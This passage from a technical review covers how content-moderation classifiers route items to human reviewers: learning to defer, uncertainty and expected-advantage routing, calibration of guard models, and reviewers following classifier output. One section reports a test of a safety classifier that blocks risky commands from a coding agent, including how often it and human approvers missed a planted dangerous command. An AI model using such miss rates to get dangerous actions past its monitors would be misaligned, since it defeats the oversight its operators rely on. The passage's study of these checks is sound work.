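This does not undermine the argument about the threshold or the result on Scenario1, which the researchers built to illustrate that argument. To see whether better classifiers existed for the other datasets, they reduced each one to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest empirical utility. On test data, this raised empirical utility on four of the six datasets, but by only 0.005 on MIMIC and 0.007 on reoffending. Empirical utility fell slightly on the other two, FICO and German credit, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. When they searched for the highest expected utility instead, empirical utility fell on five of the six, so the training method alone does not explain the mismatch.

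Bansal and colleagues answered the question in their title with "No" in the 2020 preprint and "not necessarily" in the published abstract. The second answer fits the evidence better, because the experiments used no real people, only simulated users who followed the threshold exactly and were equally accurate on every item. The researchers warn that accepting every confident recommendation could be dangerous in practice.

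### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, the system decides which items go to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

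The training data for such a system contain each item's features x, its correct label y and a reviewer's answer m. Training aims to minimise the pipeline error. Madras and colleagues described two ways to build the system. The simpler one applies the two-threshold arrangement to the score of an ordinary classifier. In the other, a neural network outputs both a prediction and the probability of passing each item to the reviewer, and training adjusts the two together. They found it helpful in some cases to stop the routing part from altering the classifier during training, so that the classifier remained a good predictor by itself. They tested their methods on simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent.

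A count of wrong final decisions has no useful gradient, so training needs a substitute. The one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* treats "defer" as an additional label. A classifier with the labels "harmful" and "harmless" gets three outputs, which are positive and add up to 1. Its loss on one item is

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] log q(defer)

Here q(y) is the output for the correct label, and 1[m = y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the classifier for predicting the correct label. The second rewards deferral only on items the reviewer got right.

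The average loss over many similar items is lowest when the outputs are proportional to three probabilities: that the item is harmful, that it is harmless, and that the reviewer is right. For example, if posts are harmful with probability 0.7 and the reviewer is right on 90% of them, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives outputs of 0.37 for "harmful", 0.16 for "harmless" and 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the posts go to the reviewer. If the reviewer were right on only 60%, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the classifier would remove the posts itself.

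This loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of wrong final decisions. Joint training has no advantage under those conditions, so it can only help when the model or the data is limited.

Even for a limited model, the loss may need an adjustment. Mozannar and Sontag, who proposed the loss, ran 200 trials with two groups of items, a linear classifier, and a reviewer who was as good as possible on one group. They compared joint training with separate training, in which one model learns the labels, another learns when the reviewer is right, and an item goes to the reviewer if the second model is more confident. With the original loss, joint training did no better, because the loss still rewarded the classifier for fitting items that the reviewer would handle, and a linear model could not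 fit both groups. When they removed that reward for every item the reviewer got right, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1).

The larger tests gave smaller differences. On CIFAR-10, with simulated reviewers who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest, joint training beat separate training by about one point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the difference grew to almost eight points, partly because separate training had to fit two networks to the same few images.

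They also used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and simulated an average annotator by drawing from those labels. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate training 95.1%. But the jointly trained system sent 48% of images to the annotator and the separately trained system only 21%, so the comparison does not show which would be better with the same number of reviews. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* avoids this problem by ranking the test items and recording accuracy after each additional deferral, so that methods can be compared at the same number of deferrals.

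The most relevant test for moderation used the same 24,783 tweets as Okati and colleagues. The simulated reviewer was less accurate on tweets that a language model had identified as African-American English. The classifier alone was right on 89.5% of tweets. Adding the reviewer raised accuracy to 92.4% with separate training and 92.9% with joint training. A routing rule given the reviewer's error rates, combined with a separately trained classifier, reached 93.2%. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that both approaches were close to the best possible on this test.

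The same experiment showed that combining a classifier with a fair reviewer can make a pipeline less fair than either alone. The researchers measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. This difference in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, but 0.449 for the two together under separate training. Joint training did not significantly reduce the combined difference.

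### Training for the cases people find hard

*Learning to Complement Humans*, by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, uses a different loss. Let q now be the strength of the system's preference for asking a person, between 0 and 1. During training, the system blends two predictions, with weight q on the person's logged answer and 1 − q on the model's. The objective is the loss of that blend plus c × q, where c is the penalty for asking. If q is near 1 for an item, the model's own prediction hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on items with a lower q. In operation, the system has to choose between the person and the model, and it asks the person if q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's confidence.

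Another version of the system estimates the value of asking the person. It uses three models: one predicts the correct label, another predicts the person's answer, and the third predicts the correct label once that answer is known. The system asks the person when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than c. Joint training adjusts all three models to improve the final decision.

In the CAMELYON16 pathology dataset, a group containing 10% of the images accounted for over 68% of the pathologists' errors. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of this group, while a jointly trained model made no errors on it. The jointly trained model made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced total loss by 2%. The dataset has 127 images, so the difficult group contained only about 13, and the size of the improvement is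 very uncertain.

Galaxy Zoo is a clearer example of standalone error and pipeline error moving in opposite directions. For one of the five galaxy classes, the jointly trained model made more errors alone than the separately trained one, but fewer when combined with people. It also queried people slightly more often for that class, though the researchers found that the extra queries could not account for all of the improvement.

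### Joint training against an ordinary classifier

Most current pipelines could start from a classifier that already works well, so the practical alternative to joint training is to keep that classifier and choose a good routing rule for it. Recent experiments support this alternative more than the early papers did.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, compared the options for pipelines with several reviewers. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and uses conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The classifier decides when the set has one label, and when it has several, the item goes to the reviewer with the best record of telling those labels apart.

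They tested it on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a set of 10,000 skin images for which they simulated nine reviewers. The strongest competitor was a method by Verma and colleagues that extends learning to defer to several people. Bary and colleagues trained it jointly from scratch, and also from a classifier that had already learned the labels. With ResNet-18, the smallest difference in setup between the methods was in their starting point, and the results were:

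| Method | CIFAR-10H accuracy | Sent to people | HAM10000 accuracy | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Joint training from scratch | 99.5% | 100% | 84.5% | 25% |
| Deferral training from an existing classifier | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Unchanged classifier, conformal routing | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

ResNet-18 is one of three image networks tested, and the other two gave similar results. On the skin images, starting from an existing classifier beat joint training from scratch by 3.7 to 5.7 points. Part of this gain may reflect longer training, since the existing classifier received another 50 rounds, which raised its own accuracy by 3.8 to 4.9 points. On CIFAR-10H, both learned methods sent every image to people. The better one was 0.4 points more accurate than conformal routing but needed 51 more reviews per 100 images. Each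 extra review therefore prevented about 0.008 errors, too few to justify the extra reviews at the earlier penalty of 0.05 errors per review.

Conformal routing would be less useful for a classifier with only two labels. A prediction set containing both "harmful" and "harmless" rules nothing out, so the method would send every uncertain item to the reviewer with the best overall record. It could help more if the classifier distinguished several kinds of violation.

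Joint training can also produce a classifier that does little better than guessing. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tested several training losses on CIFAR-10H, which has ten categories, with real annotators. An ordinary classifier was right on 88.9% of images. One of the losses produced a system that was right on about 95%, but it sent every image to people, and its classifier was right on at most 11.6%. Anyone who looked only at the system's final accuracy would have missed this. A loss that separates the classifier from the routing rule kept the classifier's accuracy at 88.9% to 89.2%.

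The paper attributes such failures partly to making labels and reviewers compete for the same total probability. For example, under the loss with a "defer" label, a label with a probability of 0.7 gets an output of 0.7 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.37, when there is one reviewer who is right 90% of the time. With ten such reviewers, each with a separate "defer" label, the divisor rises to 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, and the output for the same label falls to 0.07.

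*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared systems for detecting glaucoma in eye images. One learned system deferred mostly the positive cases, whether or not it was likely to get them wrong, a failure that would matter in moderation too. Three methods that deferred the cases with the most uncertain predictions became more accurate as they deferred more, but they were overconfident, so an operator would have to set their thresholds with care.

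Joint training has therefore worked best with small models, little training data, or reviewers whose strengths follow a simple pattern. None of these experiments compares it with a well-chosen routing rule in a working moderation service. Improving the routing rule first is safer for an operator with a strong classifier, because it leaves the classifier's accuracy intact and needs fewer reviewer answers.

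### When reviewers and policies change

The main practical objection to joint training is that a classifier fitted to particular reviewers goes out of date. People leave, get tired or improve with practice. Bary and colleagues argue that such changes usually require retraining, and that the data for it are expensive. In their experiments on CIFAR-10H, the learned methods used 50,000 labels per reviewer, against 1,500 for conformal routing. The pre-trained version of Verma's method needed between 11,400 and 17,700 labels per reviewer before it was reliably more accurate.

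People's accuracy can change a lot over a day or a work session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In CIFAR-10H, nine annotators who had passed the attention checks lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions.

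One response is to adapt the routing rule as the reviewer's accuracy changes. The paper on drift adds a component that is trained on the pattern of a reviewer's accuracy over time and, in operation, receives the results of recent decisions that someone has checked. On the tweet dataset, with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy declined over ten tweets, this raised the pipeline's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. In a replay of 200 real answers from each of three CIFAR-10H annotators, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

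Most of that gain came from knowing the usual pattern, such as a decline late in a session. Withholding all feedback about recent decisions reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. When a simulated annotator's accuracy unexpectedly and temporarily dropped by 15 points, feedback added 0.58 points. The method thus handles predictable fatigue better than surprises. No one has tested it with working moderators.

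Another reply is that a sufficiently flexible classifier suits any reviewer, so the operator can refit only the routing rule. This does not apply to a small classifier that has given up accuracy on the items its reviewers used to handle. If those reviewers leave, the classifier's mistakes on those items become pipeline errors, as in the experiment by Okati and colleagues where the new model did worse with the old routing rule.

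Madras and colleagues suggested training on answers from many people instead of one, because decision-makers tend to share some patterns. This should make the system less sensitive to any one person leaving, but it ignores individual strengths. Conformal routing lets an operator add or remove reviewers without retraining, but it assumes that a reviewer is equally good on all items with the same label. A reviewer who recognises hate speech in one dialect but misses it in another violates that assumption, and learned routing could in principle pick up the difference.

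Policy changes are harder to handle because they change the correct labels. If a platform starts to allow insults that it used to remove, a separately trained classifier becomes out of date too. Both approaches need new labels, but joint training also needs data on how reviewers decide under the new rule, and their old answers may be a poor guide. An operator who expects frequent policy changes has a further reason to keep the two parts separate.

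Under any of these approaches, the operator needs fresh evidence about the reviewers to keep the routing rule current, and that evidence comes only from items they review. If the system stops sending items to a tired reviewer, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* suggests still sending that reviewer an occasional item, which uses some review capacity on items the classifier would probably have decided better.

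## Choosing which items people review

An operator who keeps an existing classifier still has to choose which items people review when they can't review everything. Reviewers could take the items with the highest scores, those with scores closest to 0.5, or those where they are likely to improve most on the classifier's decision. These rules can select entirely different items.

Suppose a classifier removes posts that score above 0.5 and keeps the rest. Its scores are calibrated, a wrongful removal is as bad as a missed harmful post, and reviewers have time for one of these three groups of 100 posts:

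| Posts | Score | Classifier's expected errors | Reviewers' expected errors | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threats | 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Sarcastic insults | 0.55 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Coded abuse | 0.25 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

A rule based on the highest scores selects the plain threats, and a rule based on uncertainty selects the sarcastic insults. Neither rule improves the results much. The classifier and the reviewers are both poor at judging sarcasm. Reviewers are much better than the classifier at recognizing coded abuse, but neither rule selects those posts because the classifier rates them as harmless with fairly high confidence.

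Okati and colleagues showed that, for a fixed classifier, the best rule ranks items by the reviewers' expected advantage over the classifier. That rule is also the hardest to apply, because it needs an estimate of the reviewers' error on each item as well as the classifier's. Ranking by the classifier's uncertainty is simpler, and it gives the same order if scores are calibrated and reviewers are equally reliable on every item, because then only the classifier's chance of error, min(p, 1 − p), varies between items.

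### Scores and uncertainty on toxic comments

Kivlichan and colleagues compared the highest-score rule with the uncertainty rule in 2021. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The news comments simulated deployment, where comments contain topics, new words and misspellings that were rare in the training data. A simulated moderator reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the correct label.

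All the classifiers were versions of BERT, an early language model. The researchers tested five methods of producing a score:

- The ordinary model gives one score per comment.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.
- A deep ensemble averages ten separately trained models.
- SNGP changes the network so that it behaves more like a Gaussian process, a kind of model that is less certain about inputs unlike its training data.
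- An SNGP ensemble averages several such models.

They trained each version once with cross-entropy and once with focal loss, which gives less weight to comments the model already correctly classifies as harmless. For the uncertainty rule, they ranked comments by p(1 − p), which is highest when the score p is 0.5.

Their combined accuracy is the share of all comments with a correct final decision when the moderator reviews a share α of them. Because the moderator is never wrong, a final decision is correct if someone reviewed the comment or if the classifier was right without review:

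combined accuracy = P(right and not reviewed) + P(reviewed)

The reviewed comments include some that the classifier got right and some that it got wrong. Adding the ones it got right to the first term gives the classifier's own accuracy, which leaves

combined accuracy = accuracy + P(wrong and reviewed)

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong, so the last term equals α times the review efficiency:

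combined accuracy = accuracy + α × review efficiency

Two models that each send 200 of 1,000 items to reviewers show how the less accurate one can win:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90% | 88% |
| Errors before review | 100 | 120 |
| Errors among the 200 reviewed items | 40 | 90 |
| Review efficiency | 20% | 45% |
| Errors left | 60 | 30 |
| Combined accuracy | 94% | 97% |

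For model A, the formula gives 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.94, and for model B it gives 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.97. Model B makes more mistakes, but three quarters of them are among the items people check.

If reviewers are wrong on a share e of the items they see, the last term becomes α × (review efficiency − e). The difference in brackets is the reviewers' average advantage over the classifier. With e at 25%, the accuracy of model A's pipeline would fall to 89%, which is worse than having no reviewers.

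In the experiments, the uncertainty rule raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points compared with the highest-score rule. It raised the combined AUC by about 0.01 and the combined AUPRC by about 0.05. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. For both combined measures, the moderator corrects the same reviewed comments at every threshold.

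The gain in review efficiency applies only to the comments people review. If people review 1% of a million comments, a 30-point gain means they correct 3,000 more errors, which raises overall accuracy by 0.3 points. Even so, on Wikipedia comments, changing the rule for choosing which comments people review improved the combined AUC more than any change of model did, at every level of review.

In one case in the experiments, as with model B, a worse classifier made a better pipeline. The SNGP ensemble trained with cross-entropy had the highest combined accuracy when people reviewed about 5% of the news comments. By itself, it classified 96.3% of the comments correctly, compared with about 98% for every model trained with focal loss. It no longer had the highest combined accuracy when people reviewed a smaller or larger share of the comments.

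Models that did better alone, though, usually also did better when combined with human reviewers. On both datasets, the classifier with the highest AUC by itself also had the highest combined AUC. This was the SNGP ensemble on Wikipedia and the deep ensemble on news comments, both trained with focal loss. Monte Carlo dropout sometimes had the best review efficiency but never the best combined AUC. Focal loss made the models' uncertainty less predictive of their errors, but it still improved the combined AUC, by a large amount on news comments.

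Combined accuracy also depended heavily on training. On Wikipedia comments, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss improved accuracy about as much as having the perfect moderator review 10% of the comments. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.8%, while its AUC barely changed (0.9734 and 0.9730), so it was no better at ranking comments. Much of the gain probably came from where the scores fell relative to the 0.5 threshold, so an operator might have got a similar gain by moving the threshold.

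On the news comments, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, but its accuracy rose to 96.3%. It would have been 97.5% accurate if it had flagged nothing.

The paper describes the uncertainty rule as consistently better, which is true of combined AUC but not of every measure. The highest-score rule gave better combined accuracy on Wikipedia once people reviewed more than 10% of the comments. On news comments, with cross-entropy, it became better at 5%.

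Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the change to false positives, which outnumber false negatives in toxicity classification. With enough capacity, reviewers who start with the highest-scoring comments can check every flagged comment and correct all the false positives. Under the uncertainty rule, they spend part of their time on comments just below the threshold and never see the false positives with very high scores. The change came earlier on the news sites because toxic comments were rarer there.

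The experiments also suggest a better way to test a classifier's uncertainty before deployment, which is to measure how well it ranks the classifier's mistakes above its correct decisions. For models trained with cross-entropy, this test put the methods in the same order as their review efficiency at low levels of review. Common measures of calibration, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between score and label), were poor guides to performance with the moderator.

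### Setting two thresholds within a review budget

An operator needs thresholds as well as a ranking. To find them, Muric and Minton try many pairs of thresholds, discard those that would send too many items to people, and keep the pair with the best expected result on the chosen measure.

The procedure works without labels only if the scores are calibrated. If 200 items have a score of 0.9 and the classifier removes them all, it should make 20 mistakes. Perfect reviewers would make none, so the expected errors for any pair of thresholds can be calculated from the scores alone. Repeating the calculation for different review limits shows how much each additional review would reduce the expected errors.

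The paper's simulations used 10,000 items, 900 pairs of thresholds and three distributions of scores. In the distribution with equal peaks near 0 and 1, the best F1 from reviewing 20% of the items was about 0.93, and further reviews helped less and less. The theory predicts the same diminishing gains for accuracy, because a review prevents 0.5 expected errors at a score of 0.5 but only 0.1 at 0.9.

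Muric and Minton also applied the procedure to their own system for finding records that refer to the same person or thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so this is the F1 the system would achieve if its scores were calibrated and its reviewers made no mistakes. If pairs with a score of 0.98 were matches only 90% of the time, the system would make five times as many mistakes on them as the calculation predicts.

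Another limitation is that the simulations only tried lower thresholds of 0.5 or less and upper thresholds of 0.5 or more, so the range that people reviewed always included 0.5. For rare harms, the best range for a measure such as F1 may be entirely below 0.5, say from 0.15 to 0.45, and the search could not have found it.

### When 0.5 is the wrong centre

The highest-score rule only requires the scores to be in the right order. The uncertainty rule also requires a score of 0.5 to mean a 50% chance of harm, which is not true of many safety classifiers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses. Several made most of their predictions, including many wrong ones, with 90% to 100% confidence. Two of the better models still had an average gap of more than 10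 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. When a model is overconfident in this way, few items score near 0.5, and the uncertainty rule leaves many of the model's mistakes unreviewed.

Unequal penalties also move the centre. Suppose a missed toxic comment costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. Leaving a comment up has an expected cost of 5p, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/6, so a classifier that acts alone should remove anything above that. A perfect reviewer avoids the cheaper of the two, which is

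min(5p, 1 − p)

The expected cost of error without review is highest at a predicted probability of 1/6, where it is about 0.83. Review is worthwhile only between 0.1 and 0.5. The comments that look most uncertain are at 0.5, where the expected cost of error equals the cost of review, also 0.5, so reviewing them gains nothing.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested these penalties on 142,658 comments from the news collection that Kivlichan and colleagues had used. The classifier was a cheap commercial model that the paper does not name, and the share of raters who called a comment toxic served as its probability of being toxic. The table gives the cost averaged over different levels of review:

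| Which comments people review first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Raw score closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Highest expected cost, after recalibration | 0.505 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated score closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |
| Best possible order | 0.417 |

The ordinary uncertainty rule, which sends people the comments scored closest to 0.5, did well by accident because the model overestimated toxicity. Only about 24% of raters objected to a comment with a raw score of 0.5, which is fairly close to 1/6, the rate at which review helps most. After Yadav corrected the scores, the same rule did slightly worse than choosing comments at random. An operator who improves a classifier's calibration without changing the routing rule could therefore make the pipeline worse.

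An operator may also want people to decide contested posts because the decision involves a value judgement, even if review would not reduce the measured error. The model's uncertainty was slightly worse than chance at identifying the comments on which raters disagreed most, with an AUC of 0.46. Averaging the model's uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, raised the AUC to 0.75. The same method reached only 0.52 on a separate set of hate-speech comments.

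### Predicting where people do better

An operator has to predict two error rates to rank items by expected advantage. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried this with photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to decide which patients needed a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A neural network and several doctors judged each image independently. The correct label was the grade a group of doctors agreed on after discussing the image.

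The researchers trained two more small networks. One predicted whether the main network would disagree with the doctors, and the other predicted whether the doctors would disagree with each other. They subtracted the first prediction from the second to get a triage score for each image. They sent images with high scores to the main network and the rest to doctors.

Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the network alone about 4%. The paper's "optimal triage" reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, although doctors were less likely than the network to make a mistake on only about 5% of the images. A simpler rule based on the network's uncertainty, m(1 − m) for an output of m, also did better than either doctors or the network alone, but by less than the triage score. Ranking the images by the actual difference in error rates did much better than both, so better predictions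 of that difference could reduce errors considerably further.

Part of the improvement came from using the doctors' time differently. The doctors gave the same total number of grades, so if the network took half of the images, each remaining image could get two grades instead of one. A platform that can review only a small share of its posts has no such time to free up, so it would have to skip one post's review to get a second opinion on another.

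Raghu and colleagues also looked for images that an operator could safely leave to the network even if its mistakes were considered much worse than the doctors'. The network made no errors on the 35% of images selected by uncertainty, or on the 44% selected by the triage score. They chose these groups by checking where the first error appeared in the test data, so the network might still make errors on new images of the same kind. On a second set with noisier labels, selecting by uncertainty gave the larger error-free group, because two mistakes appeared early with one of the three trained versions of the error predictor.

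Using disagreement between doctors to predict human error has a weakness that matters for moderation, because several people can make the same mistake. If most reviewers miss a coded insult, they will agree with each other, and the triage score will be calculated as if they were reliable.

Recent work on language models has focused on predicting the classifier's errors and has assumed that reviewers are right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. The simple model's inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company in the field.

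For GPT-4o-mini, the text test contained about 900 decisions, of which 150 were wrong. The published costs imply that the learned predictor caught about 100 of these errors with 148 reviews. The cheapest simple uncertainty rule caught about 103 with 331 reviews. Review efficiency, the share of reviews that caught an error, was therefore about 68% with the learned predictor and 31% with the simple rule.

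The paper's cost figures overstate the benefit of the learned predictor. They fall from $132 with the simple rule to $38 with the learned predictor, but the formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving out the error's cost and then subtracting that cost from the total. With each saving counted once, the costs are about $219 for the simple rule, $123 for the learned predictor and $127 with no review. The learned predictor saves little over no review because a review costs 64% as much as an error, so checking a decision pays only if the decision has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

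The learned predictor's advantage did not carry over well to a harder dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It ranked errors better than every simple rule for all seven language models tested on the text data, but for only three of nine on the videos. The video comparisons are imprecise because the predictor had only about 800 training examples and its test sets contained only 45 errors.

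Confidence alone can still be a useful guide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people and an AI system checked facts more accurately together than either did alone when the AI's confidence determined whose rating to use. An operator without data on reviewers' errors could check that the AI's confidence is well calibrated and then start with such a rule. Later, the operator could test whether a learned predictor catches more errors with the same number of reviews.

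### When to review the highest scores first

The highest-score rule is the right one if only a person may remove content. Every post then stays up until someone reviews it, so the expected loss without review is p rather than min(p, 1 − p). In the opening example, reviewing the plain threats would now prevent 95 − 2 = 93 errors, reviewing the coded abuse would prevent 25 − 5 = 20, and reviewing the sarcastic insults would prevent 55 − 40 = 15. The uncertainty rule would select the sarcastic insults, the worst choice of the three. Ranking by expected advantage would still select the plain threats, the best choice, provided the operator counts "keep" as the classifier's decision on every post.

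Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that a pipeline of this kind could send people a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain comments. If the only aim is to prevent errors and reviewers are equally good at judging all comments, the mixture has no advantage, because each uncertain comment replaces one more likely to be harmful. The mixture could make sense if people are much better at judging some uncertain comments, or if the operator also wants labels for retraining.

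A ban on automatic removal is an extreme case of unequal penalties. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed harmful post, review is most valuable at a score of 0.9. As the penalty for wrongful removal grows, this score moves towards 1, and the best rule gets closer to reviewing the highest scores first. If missed harm is worse, it moves towards 0. The classifier should then remove high-scoring posts automatically, and people should review posts with fairly low scores.

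Large platforms rank posts by more than the probability of a violation. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the company's systems might remove a post they rated as nearly certain to break the rules, and would otherwise prioritise it for review. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists severity, how quickly a post is spreading, and the likelihood of a violation as the main factors in deciding what people review first.

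These factors fit into the same calculation because the loss from leaving a harmful post up depends on how many people will see it. A post with a 30% chance of being harmful and 50,000 future views has 15,000 expected harmful views. One with a 90% chance and 1,000 future views has 900, so a person should usually review the first post sooner, despite its lower score. Nobody knows the number of future views, though, and *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats it as uncertain and changing while a post waits for review. The best order can therefore change before a reviewer reaches the post, even if the classifier's score stays the same.

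## How reviewers decide, and how the classifier affects them

The 10,000-item example assumed that reviewers work equally well under both thresholds. But 60% of the items in their queue are harmful under the higher threshold (setting A), compared with 18% under the lower one (setting B). Setting B produced fewer errors in the example, 27.2 against 46.8, but it loses that advantage if its reviewers confirm fewer than about 68% of the harmful items they see, instead of the assumed 90%.

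Real reviewers might do that badly. They may struggle with the same items as the classifier, follow its wrong advice, ignore its good advice, or overlook harmful items because most of what they see is harmless. Most experiments on these problems come from radiology, visual search and fact-checking, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in moderation than of how often it does.

### Mistakes that people and classifiers share

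Suppose a classifier and a reviewer are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of items. But if they make mistakes on the same items, the reviewer corrects none of the classifier's mistakes, and both are wrong on 10%.

One study of an AI safety classifier allows a direct check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command, or it can run in "auto mode", where a classifier decides which commands to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about this. Anthropic gives enough figures to work out the whole table:

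| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Having these testers check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

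Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not protecting their own code. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so the 89% measures only recall.

The same kinds of posts may also be hard for both people and models. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social-media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did the same task. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. The correlation between people's times and the models' reasoning lengths was 0.85 to 0.93 when averaged over each combination of slurs, but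 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions.

This study measured effort, and the task had no correct answers, so it can't show that people and models make the same mistakes. It does suggest a risk in sending people the posts that are hardest for a model, because many of those posts will be hard for people too, like the sarcastic insults in the earlier example.

Evidence from image classification is more encouraging. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of human labels with those of 13 classifiers on small photographs. The classifiers were more accurate overall (84.5% to 90%, against about 82% for people), but they tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different mistakes from people. People were more accurate than a classifier on images where its confidence was low, and their accuracy barely varied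 with the classifier's confidence.

Liu and colleagues got a different result when they sorted the images by how hard people found them, measured by how long people took and how often they disagreed. Both people and classifiers did worse on the harder images. A classifier's uncertainty may therefore be a better guide to where people can help than signs that people find an item difficult.

In the 10,000-item example, shared difficulty alone would reverse the result only if it were severe. Suppose reviewers still confirm 90% of the 60 harmful items that both settings flag, but confirm a smaller share of the 30 less obvious ones that only B flags. If everything else stays the same and reviews are free, B still does better as long as reviewers confirm more than about 25% of those 30.

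### Following the classifier

When reviewers see a classifier's output, they may accept it without checking it enough. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied this outside safety, at a company that generates video advertisements for products. AI models called judges looked for faults such as a garbled label or a product with the wrong shape. Five of the company's reviewers then reviewed 120 advertisements with 562 scenes. They accepted or rejected each finding and added any faults the judges had missed.

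The reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. On 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, its precision was 46%. This gap is not clear evidence of over-reliance on the judge, because the two sets of scenes were different. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the review round and 47% of the separately labelled ones, so faults were probably more common in the review round.

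On the labelled scenes, the judge flagged 26 of 29 faulty scenes and 30 of 91 good ones. If it had the same recall and false-positive rate in the review round, roughly 65% of the scenes in that round were faulty and 84% of its flags were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags, so they would have been slightly too sceptical. If the judge raised more false alarms on these advertisements, reviewers could have been too trusting instead. The study can't determine which happened because it has no independent labels for the review round.

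Hiding the findings had a much clearer effect. Two reviewers checked 60 of the advertisements without seeing any findings and marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With findings on screen, the majority of reviewers had marked 58%. One person reviewed these advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with findings and 19% without. The difference remained even when reviewers without findings took at least as long as a typical review with findings. They marked 35% of scenes in those reviews, compared with 65% on the same advertisements with findings.

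The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about pronunciation. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text and 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings. The product judge still had a large influence on their decisions, for better or worse. An operator who measured these reviewers' accuracy with the findings hidden would learn little about the accuracy of a pipeline that shows reviewers the findings.

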